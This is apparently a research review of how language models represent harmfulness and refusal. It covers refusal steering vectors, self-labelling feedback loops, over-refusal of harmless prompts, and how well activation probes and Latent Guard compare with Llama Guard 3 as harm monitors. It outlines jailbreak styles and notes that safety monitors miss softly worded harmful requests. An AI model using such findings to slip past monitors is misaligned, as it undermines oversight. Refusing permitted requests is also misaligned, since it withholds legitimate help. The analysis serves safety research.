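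If this applied to refusals with $\beta = 1$, a model that refuses the Python question 60% of the time would refuse it 80% of the time after one round and 97% after three. A model that began at 40% would fall to 3% after three rounds. Repeated sampling before training would have shown that the model was undecided, but afterwards it would suggest a settled judgment, even though the question had not changed.

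He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe learning from one's own labels as sharpening, which strengthens the preferences a model already has and adds no new knowledge. They compared many rewards derived from a model's own confidence or agreement, and performance rose and then fell with all of them. The timing of the collapse depended more on the original model than on the details of the method. Sharpening helps if the model's confidence usually matches its correctness. Alarming words can break that condition for refusals by making a model confident and wrong.

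In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how far strong models can overcome bad labels. For a chosen share of problems, they replaced the true answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, did worse once half of the labels were wrong. The difference seems to come from earlier training, since Qwen had seen much more mathematics.

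This is encouraging, but the experiment assigned wrong labels to randomly chosen problems, so the model could still learn the right method from correctly labeled problems of the same type. Refusal errors cluster in certain types of prompt, so those types may have few correct labels to learn from. Rahman and colleagues also used only problems that the model could already solve some of the time.

When the model's majority vote supplied every label, results were much worse. Only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models improved steadily. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as its outputs converged. Rewarding the model's certainty instead of its agreement with the majority vote led to collapse in every setting. Rahman and colleagues did get a small Llama model to benefit from majority votes, but only after training it on worked solutions with verified answers.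 It did best when it had first been trained on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

Other remedies slow or block the loop. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by checking against true answers for 1% of the problems. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. Using fixed majority votes from the original model made training much more stable and gave comparable accuracy. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and training on agreement mostly drove it to the same letter for every question. With majority votes as the reward, a bonus for varied answers prevented this in every run where the bonus was above a predicted strength and in none where it was below. This kind of bonus contains no information about which answer is right.

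Training on agreement has also spread beyond mathematics. *ConsistRM* (2026) trained models that judge other models' replies to be consistent with themselves, without human feedback, and reports gains of 1.3 and 1.6 points for two models. A variant that rewarded confidence in individual tokens produced uniform, overconfident outputs and did worse. *KnowRL* (2025) comes closer to refusal. Its model judges several times whether a task is feasible for it, and the reward is

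$$r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\,[\,y_i = \text{majority label}\,],$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are the separate judgments. By this formula alone, a model that called every task infeasible would earn full marks. The same reward applied to "refuse" and "answer" would be satisfied by a model that refused everything.

### When steering becomes a feedback loop

Computing a vector once from refusal labels resembles only step 1 of the cycle, with refusals in place of true labels, so it is not self-training. The vector records the model's systematic errors but nothing amplifies them, so the collapses described above are not evidence against a vector that a researcher extracts once and then only studies. A feedback loop forms when researchers use the vector's scores as new labels or to select training examples, or when they train a model on the outputs of a steered model.

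*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) already uses parts of such a loop to protect a model while users fine-tune it on their own data. The method trains a teacher model on harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with helpful answers, pushing harmful prompts towards the refusal direction and harmless ones away from it. The teacher then filters the users' data by each prompt's similarity to that direction, and its refusals serve as labels for the model being fine-tuned.

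External labels constrain the first stage, but the teacher's later mistakes could reinforce themselves. If the teacher scores the Python question as harmful, the filter removes a helpful answer that would have taught the new model not to refuse such questions. However, the method runs only once and doesn't compute another direction from the resulting model.

In *SafeSteer* (2026), a steered teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless everyday instructions, yet the student trained on its outputs did not over-refuse them. This is good evidence that a student need not copy even an extreme bias from its teacher. But everyday instructions rarely contain alarming words, so this test doesn't show whether the student would answer the Python question.

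*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) also builds its vector from a model's own outputs and uses the steered model as a teacher, but an answer checker supplies the labels. A solution joins the positive group if its final answer is correct and it is within a token limit. Long correct solutions go into the other group with the wrong ones. The vector must therefore mix correctness with brevity, even though the labels are accurate for their purpose.

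*Self-Improving Model Steering* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete loop. In each round, the steered model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge ranks them, and the best and worst supply the data for the next round's steering. The judge in the main experiments was a separate reward model, but in one version the unsteered model ranked the responses. With Llama-3 8B, that version's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 2.9% without steering to 12.3% after one round and 20.4% after five, then levelled off or declined slightly.

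GPT-4o judged the wins and took no part in the loop, so the gains are real by an outside standard, at least for the general quality of replies. Zhu and colleagues did not use refusals as labels or measure whether the steering drifted towards particular wording. A few rounds may also not be enough to reveal the kind of collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw after hundreds of training steps.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) tried to update the refusal direction as fine-tuning changed the model, but the result was very unstable and often failed to control refusal, so the researchers went back to a direction computed once in advance. Shafayat and colleagues also got more stable training from labels they fixed in advance. However, a fixed direction or label keeps any errors it started with.

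No published study seems to have run the full loop for refusal, in which a model's refusals produce a vector, the vector relabels prompts, the model trains on those labels, and its new refusals produce the next vector. In the example, suppose one round of training taught the model to refuse exactly the 510 prompts that the first vector labelled harmful. The next vector would assign the same labels, and the number that match the model's refusals would rise from 976 to all 1,000. This would look like progress, even though 90 of the labels would still be wrong about whether the prompt is harmful.

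## Evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately

The worked example gave harm and refusal separate directions, $u$ and $r$. If a real model had one direction for both, no choice of labels could separate them. The most direct evidence that models have two directions comes from the July 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues. They read activations on either side of the chat template's closing tokens and checked which requests had similar activations at each position.

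### Where the disagreement prompts fall

Zhao and colleagues tested chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on plainly worded instructions without jailbreaks, and sorted the instructions into the four cells introduced earlier.

They then took activations at the last token of the user's instruction, such as the question mark in "How can I kill a Python process?", and at the last token of the whole prompt, where the template's closing tokens end. The model has read the entire request at both points. But the drop in refusals without the closing tokens, mentioned earlier, suggested to the researchers that refusal takes shape at those tokens.

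The refused harmful prompts and the accepted harmless ones served as two reference clusters, with average activations $\mu_{\text{RH}}$ and $\mu_{\text{AH}}$ at each layer. For every disagreement prompt, the researchers compared its distances to the two clusters:

$$d(x) = \lVert x - \mu_{\text{AH}} \rVert - \lVert x - \mu_{\text{RH}} \rVert.$$

With this sign, a positive value means that the prompt lies nearer the refused harmful cluster. The two tokens gave opposite results.

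| Disagreement prompts | At the last token of the instruction | At the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted harmful | Nearer refused harmful | Nearer accepted harmless |
| Refused harmless | Nearer accepted harmless | Nearer refused harmful |

Prompts group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's response at the end of the template. If a harmless Python question that the model refused followed this pattern, then at its question mark it would lie near harmless questions the model answered, and a few tokens later, at the end of the template, it would lie near refused bomb requests.

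Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring token positions. For Llama 2, these were all the tokens after the instruction and three tokens before them. They looked for a position where harmful prompts that the model accepted lay near the harmful cluster, and harmless prompts that it refused lay near the harmless cluster. Only the last token of the instruction met both requirements in all the models.

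### How much the model's behaviour still matters

The reference clusters depend partly on self-labels because they contain only harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it accepted. The same two groups remained after filtering in the 1,000-prompt example, where harm and refusal could no longer be separated. The disagreement prompts largely resolve the apparent circularity of using these groups as reference points.

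To see why, square the distances before subtracting them. With $m$ as the midpoint between the two clusters,

$$\lVert x - \mu_{\text{AH}} \rVert^2 - \lVert x - \mu_{\text{RH}} \rVert^2 = 2\,(\mu_{\text{RH}} - \mu_{\text{AH}})\cdot(x - m).$$

Finding the nearer cluster thus amounts to projecting the prompt onto the filtered vector, $1.00\,u + 0.75\,w + 1.00\,r$. This vector weights harm and refusal equally, so the comparison is not biased toward either. Each disagreement prompt has only one of the two features, so it can show which feature is stronger at a given token, provided that nothing else differs.

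In the example, wording also differs. The model tends to accept harmful requests in plain wording and refuse harmless ones in alarming wording. The table shows the average projection, $(\mu_{\text{RH}} - \mu_{\text{AH}})\cdot(x - m)$, that the disagreement prompts would have if the activations contained different mixtures of the three features. All features present have equal strength, and positive values are nearer the refused harmful cluster.

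| Features in the activations | Accepted harmful | Refused harmless | Prompts appear to group by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and wording | 0.38 | −0.17 | Harmfulness |
| Wording only | −0.12 | 0.33 | Refusal |
| Harm, wording and refusal | −0.12 | 0.33 | Refusal |
| Wording and refusal | −0.62 | 0.83 | Refusal |

Wording alone can make prompts appear to group by refusal, because wording caused the disagreements between harmfulness and refusal. The result at the end of the template is therefore weak evidence that refusal has its own representation. The result at the end of the instruction is stronger evidence for a representation of harmfulness, because prompts group by harmfulness there even though their wording favors grouping by refusal. Wrong external labels would also weaken this grouping, since any accepted "harmful" prompts that were really innocent should lie near the harmless cluster.

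Zhao and colleagues themselves raise another problem with the later token. A model might refuse the Python question because it misjudges the question as dangerous. The question's activation at the end of the template would then join the harmful cluster even if that cluster still reflected harmfulness. To rule this out, they had to change the activations and observe the effect.

### Reply inversion

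The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction by subtracting the average activation of harmless instructions from that of harmful ones. They took the refusal direction from the last token of the template. Adding either vector made the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals does not distinguish the two. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also found that adding a harm direction restored refusals that a jailbreak had suppressed. In its two models, the increase was 34 and 17 percentage points larger than with a random vector of equal length.

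In a reply inversion test, a harmful request calls for agreement instead of a refusal. The researchers put the request into a sentence about what the user wants to do, then ask the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The slides by Zhao and colleagues show the results for a request to make a cake and a request to make a bomb.

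| Request | Change to the activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | "No" |
| Make a cake | Add the harmfulness direction | "Certainly" |
| Make a cake | Add the refusal direction | "No" |
| Make a bomb | None | "Certainly" |
| Make a bomb | Subtract the harmfulness direction | "No" |
| Make a bomb | Add the refusal direction | "No" |

The harmfulness direction makes a model refuse an ordinary cake request, but in this test it makes the model answer "Certainly". A vector that only encouraged refusing words could not have both effects. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes whether the model judges a request to be harmful, while the refusal direction produces refusals without reversing that judgment.

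The second half of that conclusion is less secure, because "No" resembles a refusal. In a forum discussion of the study, a commenter asked whether the "refusal rate" in this experiment was just the rate of answering "No". A model that refused would decline to answer, so "No" might suggest that the refusal direction does not control refusal. Zhao, the first author, confirmed that the figure counted "No" answers and said that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the vector does. On this account, the vector directly encourages words with a refusing sense, and the context determines whether those words decline a request or answer a question.

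When asked what would happen if the prompt did not demand one of the two words, Zhao expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No". With this answer, Zhao concedes much of the objection. The claim that the two directions differ can still hold, but the refusal direction looks more like a preference for certain words than a decision to decline.

The reply also leaves open whether the refusal direction changes the judgment of harm at all. Suppose that steering changes the log odds of "Certainly" over "No" by

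$$\Delta \ell = a\,\Delta h - b\,\Delta t,$$

where $\Delta h$ is the change in represented harm, $\Delta t$ is the added push towards refusing words, and $a$ and $b$ are positive. The answer to the cake question was already "No", so a further push towards "No" would be invisible. The bomb question is more informative. Its answer changed from "Certainly" to "No", which means that $b\,\Delta t$ was larger than $a\,\Delta h$. But $\Delta h$ could still be above zero. The refusal direction might make a bomb request seem slightly more harmful while pushing much harder towards the word "No".

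A better test would use answers that do not themselves express refusal. A researcher could ask the model to reply "A" if the prompt could cause harm and "B" otherwise, and swap the meanings of the letters on half the trials. A vector that only favoured refusing words should then have little effect on the choice.

The harmfulness direction passes a harder test, because its effect must outweigh any push it gives towards refusing words. But reply inversion cannot distinguish a vector for harm from one for alarming wording. If the vector made a cake request seem to contain violent language, the model might also say that the request could cause harm. The test does show that the vector affects an explicit judgment about danger, which a refusal count could not show.

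### How the two directions relate across layers and models

The cosine of about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees. Activations in the smaller Llama models have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. The two directions therefore seem to be related, but only weakly. Later work reports similar values in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine of 0.16 for GPT-OSS, where the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts along the harmfulness direction were five standard deviations apart.

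*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model, the change in activations accompanying refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with cosines between −0.10 and 0.10. The two also developed at different depths. The separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaked at layer 9, while the change accompanying refusal grew in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

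The harm signal in that model was weak. Even at the peak, the groups were less than one standard deviation apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 for bell-shaped scores. Noise in a poorly estimated direction pushes its cosine with other directions towards zero, so some of the apparent separation between harmfulness and refusal could be an artefact. However, harm directions computed in different languages had cosines of about 0.9 or higher with one another, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the separation.

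*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for defending models against jailbreaks, gives the fullest account of how the relation between the harmfulness and refusal directions varies. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the two directions peaks around layer 12 and falls in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the cosine has no comparable peak and stays between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network before rising at layer 28. A single cosine is therefore a poor summary of a whole model. In Llama, harm and refusal are closely linked at layer 12 but almost independent at layer 27.

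Chua and colleagues extended the comparison to Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. The prompt's directions were most clearly separated in Llama and Gemma, and overlapped more in Mistral and Qwen. The overlap in Qwen is hard to reconcile with the low cosines reported for the same model, although the five-model comparison used only one selected layer from each model. Chua and colleagues treat this part of the structure as dependent on the model.

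They computed both vectors from the same 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. The labels came from the datasets rather than from the model. They computed the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and the refusal direction at the last token of the template. The cosines therefore compare the same contrast at two tokens, and only the clustering result of Zhao and colleagues justifies calling one vector "harmfulness" and the other "refusal".

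A model can also store the same information along different directions at different tokens, which would lower the cosine even though the meaning is the same. Chua and colleagues also computed harmfulness and refusal directions from the model's replies, which allows a rough check. In Qwen, the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the reply had a cosine of 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27. For refusal, the figures were 0.10 and 0.30. Each pair is supposed to represent a single concept, yet some pairs are hardly closer than harmfulness and refusal are within the prompt. The comparison is imperfect because a reply is much further from the instruction than the end of the template is, but it suggests that a low cosine between directions from different tokens is poor evidence that they represent different concepts.

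The directions from replies make a better comparison because both come from the same tokens and their groups differ in the right ways. With $\bar h$ as the average activation over the first 32 tokens of a reply, and leaving out the scaling to length 1, they are

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} = \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}.$$

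The model complies in both groups of the first contrast. In the second contrast, it refuses in one group and complies with harmful requests in the other, where its refusal direction has been removed. This design is close to the matching recommended earlier for separating harm from refusal.

In Llama, the cosine between these two vectors is 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27. In Qwen, it is 0.42 and 0.69 respectively. These values are high given that the average for harmful replies enters the two formulas with opposite signs. If all three averages were equally far apart, the cosine would be −0.5. At 0.69, the shift from benign to harmful replies and the shift from harmful replies to refusals have similar directions. Refusals often name the danger, so the shared direction may partly reflect talk about harm. Either way, Qwen's late layers don't separate the two concepts well while it is replying.

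Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks moved prompts away from the cluster of refused prompts, though some stayed close to the harmful cluster. Chua and colleagues examined three types of successful attack at layer 27 of Llama. Prompts that ask the model to play an unrestricted character scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal. Prompts from PAIR, which has another model rewrite a request until it works, scored low on harmfulness and high on refusal. Requests disguised as code scored low on both.

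In the first two attacks, each direction is active without the other, so the two appear cleanly separated. But the model complied with the PAIR prompts even though they scored high on its supposed refusal direction. On these prompts, the direction did not track the model's behavior. Chua and colleagues suggest that an attack needs to suppress only one of the two directions. They may be right, but a high score at the end of the template still couldn't be read simply as a decision to refuse.

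Training can also change the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that harmful prompts activated both directions together, which raised the cosine similarity between them in the trained layers. The model then refused 3.5% of the harmless XSTest prompts, down from 10.9%, and average success across four jailbreaks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%. The angle may therefore differ in a later version of the same model.

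### What the last token of an instruction contributes

The last token of an instruction varies from prompt to prompt, unlike the template's closing tokens, and may be a question mark, a full stop or an ordinary word. Chang and colleagues found in October 2026 that, in 71 of 75 pretraining runs of small models, harmfulness readings at this position largely followed which token ended the instruction.

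This matters when harmful and harmless prompts come from collections with different habits of punctuation. Suppose that harmful prompts end in a word more often than harmless ones, by a difference in frequency of $\delta$. Let $E$ be 1 if a prompt ends in a word, and let this feature add a component of length $k$ along a direction $e$. Ignoring other features, the activation is $x = H\,u + E\,k\,e$, and the difference of means is

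$$v = u + \delta k\,e.$$

A prompt's score along this vector is then

$$v \cdot x = H + \delta k^2 E.$$

A prompt's ending affects its score twice, because it is part of both the vector and the activation. With $\delta = 0.6$ and $k = 3$, ending in a word adds 5.4 to a prompt's score, while being harmful adds 1. Even if a researcher labels every prompt correctly, the vector's scores can mainly reflect punctuation.

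Shared prompt endings could also produce the grouping by harmfulness. Accepted harmful prompts may come from the same collections as refused ones and end the same way, so they would lie close together whether or not the model represented their harmfulness. The check of neighbouring positions does not rule this out. One token before the end, most instructions in both groups have an ordinary word, so a grouping caused by final punctuation would disappear there. The grouping would also disappear there if the model used the final token to combine the meaning of the whole request, which is the more favourable reading. Either explanation is consistent with only one position meeting both requirements.

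Differences in endings could also lower the cosine between the two directions. If the vector at the end of the template were exactly $u$, its cosine with $v$ would be 0.49 in this example, even though both had the same harm component. A cosine of 0.1 would require $\delta k$ to be about 10, so the effect of punctuation would have to be very strong to account for the Llama 2 figure by itself.

This objection weakens the evidence from reply inversion less than the evidence from clustering. Adding $v$ to an activation still adds $u$, even when the token component dominates the scores. If $v$ contained only a difference between words and question marks, there would be no obvious reason for it to change the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly". Reply inversion is therefore some evidence that the harmfulness direction contains information the model uses to judge danger, but the objection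 casts doubt on using the same vector to measure how harmful a prompt is.

The larger models that Zhao and colleagues tested may depend less on final tokens, but their position-based account still needs a direct check. Taking activations from the end of the instruction was also the suggested way to weaken the relabelling loop, and it would achieve little if those activations reflected punctuation instead of refusal. Researchers could test for this by ending every instruction with the same punctuation mark or by comparing only prompts that share a final token. An untrained copy of the network would be another useful control. It cannot detect harm, but it already gives different tokens different activations, so if its activations group by harmfulness, the grouping must come from surface features of the text.

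## Testing a vector against labels from outside the model

Scoring the prompts a vector came from proves very little about the vector, although it is the quickest check. Neuroscientists ran into the same problem in brain imaging. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call it double dipping, which means using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it.

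### Circular analysis

Their demonstration used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks. Using all the scans, they selected the spots in one brain region where activity differed between conditions. They then split the scans into training and test halves and tried to identify the task from the activity at those spots. Accuracy was above 90%, but random numbers gave equivalent results, because the selection had already used the test half. When they selected the spots independently of the test half, accuracy fell to chance (50%) for both the random numbers and the tasks. Accuracy for the category of object fell to about 75%, still above chance.

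Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this kind in 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They don't conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may be small or affect only a minor result.

A difference of means can produce the same illusion. Suppose every activation consists of $d$ random numbers unrelated to the prompt, and each group contains $n$ prompts. Each activation makes up $1/n$ of its own group's average, so it resembles that average slightly more than the other one. When the researcher scores these same prompts, the two groups lie about

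$$\sqrt{2d/n}$$

standard deviations apart. With 4,096 dimensions and 128 prompts per group, the gap is eight standard deviations and the AUROC is practically 1, although the vector would score 0.5 on new prompts. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, so the effect is smaller in practice.

Choosing the best of many candidates also inflates its score. If a researcher compares 160 useless vectors, unrelated to one another, on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, the best would reach an AUROC of about 0.69 by luck. Its final score should therefore come from a separate set of prompts.

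### Fresh prompts and fresh labels

Testing on new prompts removes errors due to chance but doesn't correct a biased labelling rule, such as treating every refusal as a sign of harm. Taking the prompts from a different collection doesn't help either if the model's behaviour decides which ones are kept. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) built its refusal direction using 100 harmful instructions from four collections and tested it on 100 from a fifth. The model had refused all 200, which suits a study of steering but means the test includes no harmful prompts that the model accepted. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* counts removing outliers as circular analysis when the reason for removing them bears on the result. A test of harm detection is circular in this way if it leaves out prompts where the model's behaviour and the harm label disagree.

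*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes another form of circularity, in which researchers inadvertently present existing knowledge as a discovery. Rubinov estimates that this has affected more than three thousand studies, and recommends testing each proposed discovery against a benchmark model that already contains the known facts. For a harm vector, the known facts are that harmful requests often contain alarming words and that models usually refuse them. A high score against outside labels therefore means little until the researcher compares it with the scores of a simple word count and of the model's refusals.

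### The disagreement-prompt test

Even a test with correct external labels can mislead. The table scores three vectors from the 1,000-prompt example, leaving out noise.

| Vector | AUROC for refusal, all prompts | AUROC for harm, all prompts | AUROC for harm, 114 disagreement prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused against accepted (self-labelled) | 0.9997 | 0.987 | 0.025 |
| Harmful against harmless (externally labelled) | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.38 |
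| Harmful against harmless, accepted only | 0.953 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The self-labelled vector looks like an excellent harm detector on the full set, yet it gets the disagreement prompts almost exactly backwards. AUROC compares every harmful prompt with every harmless one, which makes 250,000 pairs here. Only 3,240 of those pairs match an accepted harmful prompt with a refused harmless one, and all of the vector's mistakes are among them. In terms of the refusal rates used earlier, such pairs make up a share

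$$(1 - r_{\text{harmful}})\,r_{\text{harmless}}$$

of the total. That is 1.3% in the example and 0.25% for a model that refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. A vector could get every one of those pairs wrong for the better-behaved model and still score 0.9975.

Researchers should therefore report the AUROC on disagreement prompts separately, along with the number of these prompts. With 60 accepted harmful prompts and 54 refused harmless ones, a useless vector would usually score between 0.39 and 0.61 by chance, so a small difference in this test is weak evidence.

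Refusal isn't always the cause of a low score, because the disagreement prompts also differ in wording. Counting only alarming words would give a score of 0.20 on them. When only disagreement prompts with the same type of wording are compared, the self-labelled vector gets every pair wrong and the externally labelled one gets every pair right. The externally labelled vector has a larger harm component than refusal component, but refusal and wording together outweigh harm, so it scored only 0.38 when prompts with different types of wording were also compared.

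The test also depends on knowing what the model really accepted. To find accepted harmful prompts for their clustering at the end of the instruction, Zhao and colleagues recorded the models' behaviour with the template's closing tokens removed. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated this on 18 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* and found that refusals fell mainly because the replies became incoherent. For Llama-3-8B, removing the tokens raised the number of "accepted" harmful prompts from 39 to 226, but the share that the model had really complied with fell from 88% to 10%.

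This weakens the clustering evidence. The model might refuse many of those prompts if they were given with its normal template. If so, they would lie near other refused harmful prompts whether the activations reflected harmfulness or refusal.

### Sources of external labels

External labels differ in how far they depend on the model under study. The table lists four sources, starting with the most independent.

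| Source | Dependence on the model under study | Its own disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | None, if they see only the prompts | People differ over borderline requests |
| A written policy | Little, unless the developer trained the model on the same policy | Policies cover different topics, and people read them differently |
| Safety classifiers | Some, through similar training data and similar reactions to wording | Verdicts depend on the classifier and its threshold |
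| Other models' refusals | A good deal, through shared causes of refusal | Models often differ on borderline prompts |

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that treats disagreement between human annotators as a sign of ambiguity instead of error. A researcher can record the share of annotators who called each request harmful, and check whether the vector gives divided cases intermediate scores. A written policy makes the standard explicit, although someone still has to apply it. Mishra and colleagues also had a commercial model judge each prompt against a written definition of harm, and it detected harm better than either the activation-based methods or the models' refusals.

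Safety classifiers are convenient, but they tend to miss the same harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt wording without changing their intent. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and 4% of those it answered.

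Gemma refused some requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were worded more softly. For 86% of these requests, two independent graders judged at least one of Gemma's answers harmful. So even if the softer wording made the requests milder, most were still harmful, and both the model and the classifier missed many of them.

A test can favour the wrong vector if its labels share the model's errors. In the 1,000-prompt example, suppose a classifier wrongly calls 25 of the refused harmless prompts harmful and 20 of the accepted harmful prompts harmless. The 25 have alarming wording, the 20 have plain wording, and the other 955 labels are correct. Against these labels, the self-labelled vector's score rises from 0.987 to 0.994, while the score of the vector from accepted prompts falls from 1.000 to 0.991. The vector that depends more on refusal now scores higher. A classifier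 trained on outputs from models similar to the one under study is likely to share that model's errors, so its labels are only partly external.

Some classifiers read the model's reply as well as the prompt, so their labels can depend on whether the model refused. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) finds that cues of refusal in a text can make guard models classify it as safe, and that this tendency is consistent with an imbalance in their training data. A researcher who wants labels for requests should therefore give the classifier only the request.

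Other models' refusals are poor labels for harm because a question that triggers a refusal in one model often does so in several. They are more useful for isolating what is peculiar to the model under study. Mishra and colleagues compared 15 models on one set of 1,048 prompts and found that any two models differed in whether they refused on between 115 and 317 of the prompts.

### Wording shortcuts

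A vector can pass a test against correct labels by responding to wording rather than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are classifiers on a model's activations, to separate malicious from benign prompts. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. A naive Bayes classifier using only counts of words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%, so a high score on this test doesn't require understanding harm.

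They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". With Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca correctly classified 99.5% of the original prompts but only 20.6% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions in a different style, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe seems to have learned the phrasing of AdvBench requests. The probes also flagged between 40% and 80% of the safe XSTest prompts.

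They also found that a Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca recognised only 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. This result is harder to interpret because HarmBench contains no harmless prompts. The probe may have ranked prompts badly, or its threshold may have been too high for HarmBench.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) separates these possibilities by pairing harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic. Its five probes had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad mixture of prompts, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs, so the ranking itself was worse. The thresholds also failed, catching at least 94% of the harmful requests but blocking 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The rankings were still well above chance, so the probes had learned something beyond the topic.

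Models may be able to recognise harm even when probes do poorly. Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand more than the probes extract. However, the test used ordinary benchmark prompts, which can also be classified well by counting words. The harmless versions that keep the malicious sentence structure would have been a harder test.

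Maruyama and Pace ran a test close to the untrained-network control suggested earlier. They computed harm directions at 39 points during the training of OLMo 3 7B, using BeaverTails for harmful prompts and Alpaca for harmless ones. The AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialisation, before the model could have learned what harm is. When a language model reworded the test prompts with different vocabulary, the AUROC at these early points fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, then gradually improved with training. The report is exploratory, and the forum where they posted it rejected it under a rule against text written with language models, so the result still needs to be confirmed.

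One remedy is to include both harmful and harmless prompts in every style of wording. Karne fine-tuned a safety classifier on harmful requests at all three levels of directness and on ordinary harmless prompts. The classifier flagged 16% of indirectly worded harmless requests, apparently because it had seen indirect wording only in harmful ones. Adding harmless requests at all three levels to the training data reduced this to 1.1%, and the classifier still caught 89% of the indirect harmful requests that the model answered. Balancing the prompts for a steering vector in the same way should also help.

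### Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3

Zhao and colleagues turned their finding about harmfulness into a detector called Latent Guard. It compares a prompt's activations at the last token of the instruction with the average for harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones. In the form that Mishra and colleagues reproduced, the score is

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[\cos\!\left(x^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}\right) - \cos\!\left(x^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}\right)\right],$$

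where the sum covers the model's $L$ layers and its initial embedding. A prompt with a score of zero or more counts as harmful.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 on refused harmless prompts, accepted harmful prompts and successful jailbreaks. They report that the two were competitive overall, with Latent Guard better especially on refused harmless prompts and jailbreaks that use persuasion. For persuasion prompts on Qwen2, they report 75% accuracy for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. All three kinds of prompt are suited to distinguishing harm from refusal, and the result suggested that activations could reveal harm that both the model's behaviour and a separate classifier missed.

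Mishra and colleagues got much less favourable results on 15 models. They followed the original training procedure, which uses 100 harmful prompts that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. Their main test set contains 2,248 prompts that look more like the opposite class, such as harmful requests with a respectable justification and harmless ones with violent vocabulary. The table shows medians across the models. Every method except refusal has its threshold set so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

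| Method | AUROC for harm | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, end of template | 0.78 | 44% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |
| The model's own refusals | | 32% |

Llama Guard 3 beat the published version of Latent Guard, which reads the end of the instruction, in every model. The word-frequency classifier was trained on 20 times as many examples as Latent Guard, but training Latent Guard on the same number raised its AUROC only to 0.65.

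The results for persuasion can probably be reconciled. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11% of the persuasive requests whose plain versions it flagged, which fits its low accuracy in the original comparison. But it ranked persuasive requests better than Latent Guard did, so its weakness was mainly a threshold too high for this kind of wording.

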